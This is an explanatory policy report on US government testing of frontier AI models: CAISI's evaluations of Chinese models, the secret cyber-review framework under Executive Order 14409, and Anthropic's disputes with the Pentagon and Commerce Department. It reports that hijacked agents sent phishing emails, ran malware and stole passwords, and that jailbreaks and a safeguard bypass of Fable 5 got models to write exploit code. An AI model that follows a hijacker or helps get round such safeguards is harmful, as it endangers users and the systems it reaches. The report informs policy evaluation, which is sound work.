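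Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on American frontier models to follow a hijacker's instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. With a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

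Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The administration wants the world to buy American AI and benefits from such a finding, so how CAISI reached it is worth checking closely. For example, CAISI based its cost comparison on one American model, which cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance.

Later evaluations were more mixed. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40% of the Cybench hacking challenges, the same as V3.1, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. On one set of competition math problems, it scored 93.1%, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%.

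Kimi's political results also depended heavily on the language of the test. The model agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when the testers asked in Chinese, but with only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had added questions since September, so these figures cannot be compared with the earlier ones for DeepSeek. CAISI's three publications on Chinese models between May and July 2026 contain no results on censorship or talking points, although the plan specifically called for research on both.

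### How CAISI measures the gap

On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. To get from benchmark scores to months, it borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

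pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded results, then puts the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a given task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. That 460-point gap means about 14 times the odds, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, the formula would give GPT-5.5 a success rate of about 93%. V4's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

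DeepSeek had reported that V4 matched American models that were only about two months old. The choice of benchmarks explains much of the disagreement, as the scores in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) show. The report compares GLM-5.2, a later open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, with V4 and three American models.

| Benchmark (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
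|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (writing software exploits) | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking challenges) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
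| SMT 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

The Chinese models have nearly caught up on mathematics and science questions, partly because all the models score too high for these tests to separate them. They remain far behind in hacking and on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, so developers cannot train on its answers. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, but because PortBench is private, outsiders cannot check whether it is a fair test.

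Stating the gap as a single number of months also hides differences between skills. CAISI gave five fields equal weight in the V4 evaluation, so the one benchmark for abstract reasoning, where V4 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%, counted as much as the three mathematics benchmarks combined. V4's hacking score was an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the challenges and used the formula to fill in the rest. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had general abilities similar to those of an American model from December 2025 (about six months behind), but cyber abilities similar to those of one from February 2026 (about four months behind).

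Testing conditions also affect the results. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the instructions, the software around the model and the amount of computation allowed. It reproduced some of the developers' own scores to check that it had set up V4 and GLM-5.2 correctly.

Safeguards are even harder to compare. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights and warned that results from Z.ai's own service might differ, because Z.ai could add filters there. It tested the American models with their companies' filters on. The comparison is realistic for an attacker choosing between downloading GLM-5.2 and subscribing to an American service, but it is weaker evidence of which company trained its model to behave better. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove its refusal training, so tests that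 use only prompts show the minimum an attacker could get from it.

Some of the findings on GLM-5.2 were favourable to its developer. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against the model. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests, though it never refused in ten long exploit-writing tasks, and it answered sensitive biological questions far more often than the American models. The evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 found it cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The favourable results make it harder to dismiss the evaluations as advertising for American companies.

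The American half of the comparison depends on the companies' cooperation. For the ability tests, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that had their filters disabled and are not available to the public. With the public versions, refusals would have lowered the American scores and made the Chinese models look closer in ability than they were.

In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 before its weights were public. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by the 27th. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on the 23rd. The evaluators ran only a small selection of tests because of the way the model was hosted, and its overall cyber score was based on ExploitBench alone. K3 scored 32% on that benchmark, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's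 earlier report had given GLM-5.2 about 21%, and the assessment does not explain the difference, but K3 is ahead on either figure. K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, which was the most serious outcome. The leading models did so on 20 of 41 tasks on average.

The evaluators also tested K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached 28.5. Later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so the difference between 17 and 28.5 is larger than it looks. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated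 network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so this success shows a danger to small, poorly defended companies more than to well-protected ones.

### Testing for federal purchasing

In March 2026, CAISI signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges many of the federal government's purchases, on testing AI for federal buyers. Both parties were government bodies, so no developer had to sign it. The memorandum fits two of the plan's recommendations, which were to give agencies guidelines for evaluating AI for their own work and to create a GSA "procurement toolbox" from which any agency could choose among several models.

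Purchasing could give the government more influence over developers than the voluntary testing agreements do. A developer loses little by refusing to show CAISI an unreleased model, but a company that wants federal customers has a reason to accept whatever tests the buyer requires. Those tests would have to suit the work the agency wants the model to do. A model's score on hacking challenges may matter to an intelligence agency, but it is little evidence of whether the model can process benefit claims accurately.

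The GSA has built much of the toolbox, including negotiated agreements with AI suppliers and USAi, a platform where agencies can test and use models from several companies. But as of late August 2026, the Wilson Center had found no public evidence of how agencies used CAISI's evaluations in buying AI or making other decisions. It attributes this partly to confusion in the industry about what benchmarks are good for. The same audit also cites a Government Accountability Office finding that four purchasing agencies, including the GSA, were not systematically collecting lessons from the AI they had already bought.

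## The June 2026 order on cyber-capable models and its unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026, four weeks after NIST announced CAISI's new agreements, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It created a second voluntary route for developers to show the government an unreleased model. This route covers only the danger that a model could attack computer systems. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and defends the government's secret networks, has the main say over which models qualify.

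### From Mythos to the signing

The order was a response to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had kept from the public in April. Mythos had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. By early June, Anthropic put the number of serious vulnerabilities in open-source software alone at 6,202, Business Standard reported. About 50 organisations had access to the model at first. Anthropic raised the number to about 200 on the day Trump signed the order, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

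Officials wanted federal agencies to use Mythos to find security flaws in their own networks, but they also feared what attackers could do with later models. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, led the work on a policy and met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April. Tom's Hardware cites reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made government review compulsory. A later draft made the review voluntary but gave the government 90 days with each model.

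Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony at the last minute. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the text and worried that it would weaken the United States in its race with China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former adviser on AI, had reportedly objected to him in person. The version Trump signed twelve days later reduced the 90 days to a maximum of 30.

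Sacks defended the change in a post quoted in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*. He argued that 30 days, which lawyers had told him meant calendar days, would let companies fit the government's review around their other pre-release work without delays. His argument has some force, because developers replace their best models every few months and a 90-day wait could use up much of a new model's time as the market leader.

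Sacks also wrote that the framework would apply only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", and not to minor new versions. The order contains no such exemption. It calls for a threshold, and if that threshold stayed fixed, every minor successor to a covered model would probably cross it too. Sacks can be right only if the NSA keeps raising the threshold. This is possible, since the agencies have to "develop and maintain" their benchmark. The law firm Cooley reads this phrase as a sign that the benchmark will rise as frontier models improve (*AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, 2026).

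### What section 3 sets up

The rules on frontier models are in section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The section gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to do the work it required. They had to consult several other officials, including the director of NIST. The order never mentions CAISI, although less than a year earlier the AI Action Plan had put it in charge of testing frontier models for national security risks.

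The order required the departments to produce a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework. The process measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Trump's order relies on measured ability, whereas Biden's used a published amount of training computation. Measured ability is a better guide to danger, but the law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify.

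The order gives the final decision to the NSA director, who must consult the National Cyber Director (the president's chief adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The wording is slightly ambiguous because the departments are to "determine the threshold", and the next sentence has the NSA director make "such a determination". On a strict reading, the director sets the threshold and the order names no one to apply it to a particular model. Lawyers at Cooley and Ropes & Gray assume the director does both.

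Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under terms that protect the developer's secrets. The developer and the government can also choose "trusted partners" together. These organisations get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

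Section 2 of the order shows what officials hoped the partners would do. It directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches, and CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. On 10 June, CISA issued a directive requiring civilian agencies to change how they decide which flaws to fix first. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* calls the directive the clearest enforceable result of the order for those agencies.

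Section 3 ends with a clause that bars officials from using the section to require a licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. The clause leaves the government's powers under other laws intact, and in the same summer the administration made Anthropic suspend access to Claude Fable 5.

The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in the next year's budget, and that the order did not make clear what resources the benchmarking would need. Under a closing provision, the order creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not sue based on the order alone.

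### When the 30 days begin

The order places the 30-day review before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", but many news reports got this timing wrong. Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press wrote that the government would vet the most advanced systems for up to a month "before their public release", and Business Standard described the timing the same way. *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) is one of the few news accounts that point out the difference. It adds that 30 days is a maximum and that a company does not have to wait for the testers to finish.

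The press's mistake hardly matters if partners receive a model only days before the public. It would have mattered a great deal with Mythos, which selected companies had in April and the public still did not have in June. Under the press's version of the rule, banks and technology companies could have used such a model for weeks before the government's review began, whereas the order gives the government access first.

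To see how the steps fit together, suppose a developer wants to give a new model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 12 April.

| Date | Step | What the order provides |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | The developer asks whether the model is a covered frontier model | Developers may ask while a model is still under development |
| 18 January | The NSA director decides that it is | No deadline for the answer |
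| 30 January | Government testers get access | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| February | Officials and the developer choose a bank and a power company as partners | A joint choice, with no criteria |
| 1 March | The bank and the power company get the model and look for flaws in their own systems | No government approval needed |
| 12 April | The public gets the model | No rule |

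The testers in this example get the model 72 days before the public does. Their own window contains only 19 working days because of weekends and a federal holiday. That is one fewer than the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. By UK AISI's estimates, that is enough time for automated tests and a manual follow-up, but a full expert attack on the model could take longer.

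Suppose the testers find on 25 February that the model can break into a common type of industrial control system. They can tell the developer, who may postpone the release, add safeguards or go ahead on 1 March as planned. The order also does not specify whether the government keeps its access after 1 March, when it might want to check a fix.

### The memorandum of 5 June

Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which covers the government's own use of AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directs the security agencies to cooperate with companies so that staff across national security can use the best frontier models. It also requires the AI systems that the agencies adopt to be reliable, steerable and controllable.

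The memorandum also directs the agencies to protect the companies' frontier models, and the data centres that run them, from foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The NSA's help comes through its AI Security Center and could include sharing information and joint testing with the companies.

Under the order and the memorandum, the NSA judges how dangerous a model is and helps its developer protect it from theft. The agency may also want to use the model, since one that is very good at breaking into networks is valuable for spying on foreign networks as well as dangerous in an attacker's hands. The order requires terms on how the government may use a submitted model, so the framework should specify whether the NSA can do anything besides test it, but outsiders have not been able to check because the framework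 is unpublished.

### A framework that officials would not publish

The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the three companies returned joint edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. One of their requests was to continue A/B testing during development without government interference, and the White House agreed, according to Politico reporting summarised in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In A/B testing, a company gives different users different versions of a model and compares the results.

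On 3 August, a White House official said that the framework was complete by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the official would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Talks with industry about "next steps" were under way with "many more" companies than the three that had commented on the draft. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports the same confirmation and also gives no details.

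The order classifies the benchmark, and the threshold is also secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) emphasises that the order does not classify the framework. The official did not claim that the framework was classified, but told Axios that the government would not "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified.

At a briefing the next day, officials told companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia that the government would not publish the framework but would hold a public event to promote it later in the month (Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, written before the briefing, reports that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not yet seen the details. They had presumably seen the draft but not the final version.

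According to leaked details, the framework applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities, not to open-weight models. Politico's sources also said that the reviews would cover only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper ones.

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August asking for a public framework. They wanted to know which agencies would decide that a model was a security risk, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. By 9 September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right was also calling for publication, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

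On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House still had not published the framework's text or indicated when it might. The White House did not answer CBS's repeated requests for comment. Neither the government nor the companies have to release a review's results or disclose that it took place. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer would matter to Britain, whose testing institute depends on the same developers.

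### What the lawsuit brought out

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group wanted the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the reviews. The group asked the court to order disclosure of the unclassified records by 30 September, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

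The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. The government still declined to hand over the key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The fullest account of its reply is *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a small news site. On 30 October, the National Cyber Director's office sent an index of 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld every page.

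The index does list a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly under the exemption for national security, which applies to classified information. This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August about unclassified material. Officials may have classified all or part of the text, but the index as Bot Mutiny describes it does not explain the change.

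Another seven-page record is a draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, three days after the abandoned signing. In it, the National Cyber Director's office discusses legal authority with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows. The government cited this draft as its record on the legal basis for the framework and for the clearinghouse, which it named GOLD EAGLE.

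The other 28 records, dated from 25 June to 17 September, are emails and one Commerce Department letter telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. So officials were clearing partners five weeks before the date on the framework, and the system was already in use when the White House announced that it was ready. The government says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists, which suggests the companies proposed their own customers and officials approved or rejected them.

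Allen claims that the executive branch is "now choosing which companies can release their products". Section 3 gives it no power to do so, and the index does not show that it has done so. The emails do support his other claim, that officials help decide which customers get early access. By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons for secrecy.

### Submitted models and the link to CAISI

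OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review. CBS News reported that he called the process "productive". He also spoke of working closely with "the safety institutes in the U.S., the U.K. and elsewhere", which sounds more like CAISI and UK AISI than the NSA. It is unclear from his remarks whether the American review used the NSA's benchmark, CAISI's tests or both, or whether Astra counted as a covered frontier model. UK AISI tested Astra separately.

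*Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*, from the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, mentions an alleged private agreement by OpenAI to limit its most advanced models to partners the government had selected. The site provides no supporting document, though the emails in the index would be consistent with such an agreement.

The NSA has not named any participants. Its deputy director said in late August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Companies can take part without saying so, so the lack of a public statement about a model such as Google's Gemini 4 Argon would not show that Google had kept it from the government.

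The order does not replace CAISI's agreements, and Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations that were already under way. The published outlines of the framework and the agreements differ in several ways.

| | CAISI's agreements | The order's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies in charge | CAISI, with help from other agencies | Treasury, NSA and CISA, which consult NIST |
| Risks | National security risks, including cyber, biological and chemical ones | Cyber only |
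| Models | Models from five developers that have signed | Models above a secret threshold, from developers that opt in |
| Time with the model | Not published | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Tests after release | Yes | Not mentioned in the order |
| Early access for outside organisations | Not mentioned | Developer and government choose them together |

The NSA could have examined an unreleased model without the order, because CAISI's agreements already provided for classified testing and help from other agencies. The order added an official threshold and gave the government a role in choosing the first customers. It may also have made the review harder for a developer to refuse, since the request now came from the president.

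A company with a powerful new model could face two reviews, one by CAISI for several kinds of risk and one by the NSA for cyber risks. In August, the White House was still working out what NIST and CISA would do in the evaluations, according to Campus Technology. It would be sensible for CAISI to run the unclassified tests and share the model with the NSA, so that the developer sets up access only once. It is unknown whether the seven pages provide for this.

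### Who should check the NSA's work

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch mistakes. The 2024 tests, in which o1 had trouble with its tools, showed how easily such mistakes happen. If the NSA missed one, a dangerous model could be wrongly judged below the threshold and released to customers without an early review.

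Liu would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the evaluations. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision. She accepts that adding another assessor takes time and money, which is a serious drawback when the whole window is 30 days.

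The proposal would probably catch technical errors better than political ones. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate the assessors and already pays for much of their work. A centre in that position can tell the NSA that a test is badly built, but it is less likely to complain publicly that officials have treated a company unfairly.

*Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) acknowledges that publishing the benchmark could show adversaries which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Secrecy also keeps developers from training their models on the questions. But Hickok argues that the order allows too much secrecy, because it requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes.

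A columnist in Semafor's *View* offers a different defence of secrecy. He thinks the science of AI safety is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe, so the government has little to hide yet. He sees the real use of the reviews as giving officials early knowledge of new abilities that could help with attack and defence, which a government would want to keep private anyway. This is plausible given the NSA's role. His argument also implies that the public should not treat a completed review as evidence that a model is safe.

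These arguments justify hiding the test questions and perhaps the scores, but they are weaker as a defence of hiding the rules. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* proposes that the government classify only details that would help an attacker and publish the rest, including the definition of a covered model. Publishing the definition is harder to justify than the article suggests, because an exact threshold could reveal something about the benchmark. Publishing the appeal process, the limits on how agencies may use a model and the rules for storing company data would reveal much less.

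### Who gets a model early

The order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Early access could let a bank use the newest model to find and fix flaws in its systems before attackers find them, while its competitors wait. Ropes & Gray warns of a tiered market in which some companies regularly get the best models first. According to Tom's Hardware, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told The Register that such provisions could lead to "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

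Liu suggests that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what an organisation does. They might, for example, favour companies that run power grids or maintain widely used software. The government says it is withholding the partners' names because they come from confidential customer lists. General criteria would name no customers, so that reason does not apply to them.

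Doc McConnell, a former CISA official, objects to the whole closed process. He told Federal News Network that classified benchmarks, nondisclosure terms and early-access pilots would delay getting the models to the people who defend networks. The order tries to address this by giving selected defenders the model before attackers can get it and having the clearinghouse pass on what they find. Much of the benefit then depends on whether organisations such as small hospitals can act on a list of flaws. Tonya Ugoretz, a former FBI cybersecurity executive, told the same outlet that organisations could be flooded with technical findings they lack the staff to deal with.

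### What happens if developers stay away

The Congressional Research Service warned that even if no major developer refuses, dangerous models could escape a useful review because the definition of a covered model might be too narrow or the review might be too short to find the risks. It also warned that storing sensitive details about many models in federal systems would create a target for hackers, which gives developers a reason to hesitate.

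Keeping the framework secret makes companies that have not read its terms less likely to opt in. Some in the industry told Semafor that firms that were not briefed might stay out because they did not know enough about the framework. Large developers already have security teams and government contacts, so they can manage a secret process more easily than start-ups can.

Critics also have the opposite worry, that companies will be unable to refuse. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the framework is a "de facto licensing regime". Campus Technology points to the government's influence through contracts, research funding and export controls. Both worries can be justified, because a company that depends on federal contracts may feel obliged to submit its models, while one without them can ignore the scheme.

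Supporters value the voluntary design because it cannot delay a model's release. Victoria Espinel of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, praised the phased approach. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology welcomed the attempt to avoid mandatory licensing, though he said the order should not become a way to punish companies for political reasons. His organisation later wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework.

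The reported exclusion of open models leaves a gap in testing before release, even if every eligible company takes part. CAISI can download an open model without permission, but usually only after everyone else can too. If testers find a problem after release, the developer of a closed model can add a filter or cut off a customer, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. A review before release would therefore be more useful for an open model than for a closed one.

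## Government pressure outside the agreements: two disputes with Anthropic

Anthropic signed one of the first two testing agreements in August 2024 and later renegotiated it with CAISI. In 2026 the US government twice used powers unrelated to that agreement against the company. The Defense Department objected that Anthropic restricted its models too much, and the Commerce Department later objected that Anthropic had not restricted one of them enough.

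### What Anthropic refused the Pentagon

The Defense Department, which also calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in military operations in 2024. By early 2026 it wanted to be able to use them for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

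The talks failed. On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). No American business had received this designation before, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The dispute was about how a customer could use Claude; Anthropic had not refused to let the government test it.

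### Two statutes and two courts

The department made one designation under a defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, and another under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Different courts review decisions under the two laws, so Anthropic had to sue twice, as Mayer Brown (2026) explained in March.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the § 3252 designation on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August. She found that the designation was invalid under the statute and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out about the use of AI. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" and described the government's evidence as "slim".

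The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on the FASCSA designation, upholding it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority noted that restrictions trained into Claude had stopped government users from completing some tasks. The department could therefore reasonably worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

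FASCSA covers the risk that someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that this required malicious intent, but the majority disagreed. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude once it was in use. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

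Differences between the statutes explain part of the split, but the courts also disagree about the government's motive. Lin found that the government was punishing speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that it had excluded a supplier for rejecting an essential contract term. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the department faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the department to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military.

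By mid-November, Anthropic had asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The FASCSA designation remains in force, but a permanent injunction blocks the other designation, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Contractors may have to report where they use Anthropic's products in government work and remove them if the department requires it.

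The designations did not end the testing. NIST announced CAISI's renegotiated agreements in May, while the FASCSA designation was in force. In June the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, joined CAISI in reviewing the safeguards on a new Anthropic model. Lin considered the Pentagon's continued efforts to work with Anthropic inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The D.C. Circuit gave those efforts little weight because it considered the work limited. Testing is easier to reconcile with the designation than continued use, because an agency that distrusts a supplier still has reason to find out what its models can do.

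### How Fable 5 went offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before the launch. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release date several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

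Two days after the launch, Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios.

Accounts of the next day, 12 June, differ. According to the Miami Herald, David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused". A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Another source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic did argue that the flaw was minor, and officials may have taken this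 as a refusal.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The restriction covered Anthropic's foreign employees but not American users. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

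The Congressional Research Service describes the administration as "requiring" the suspension, which is accurate about the effect. The evidence that officials intended the suspension comes from one unnamed US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). According to the official, Trump directed Lutnick to call Amodei. Amodei read the letter, realised that it effectively meant taking the models offline, and called back. Lutnick replied that taking them offline was the goal.

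### Whether using a model counts as an export

The letter cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown (2026) described in June. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The letter mentioned this risk but did not explain why these two models posed it.

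Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether either ground supports the order. Under the export rules, "releasing" technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. But someone who types a question into Fable sees only the answer, not the weights or code. The department has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

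The Commerce Department could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, as Anthropic has often warned. The rules on releases to foreigners are a precedent against this argument, because they exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The letter also covered foreign nationals of every country, whereas the regulation on military intelligence applies only to a defined set of countries. Legion Legaltech, a company, sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

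### The evidence behind the letter

The test Amazon reported is the only one known to have prompted the letter. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the test on its own initiative. Fortune (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in Amazon's test the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could check the claim. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who received the report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed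 "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

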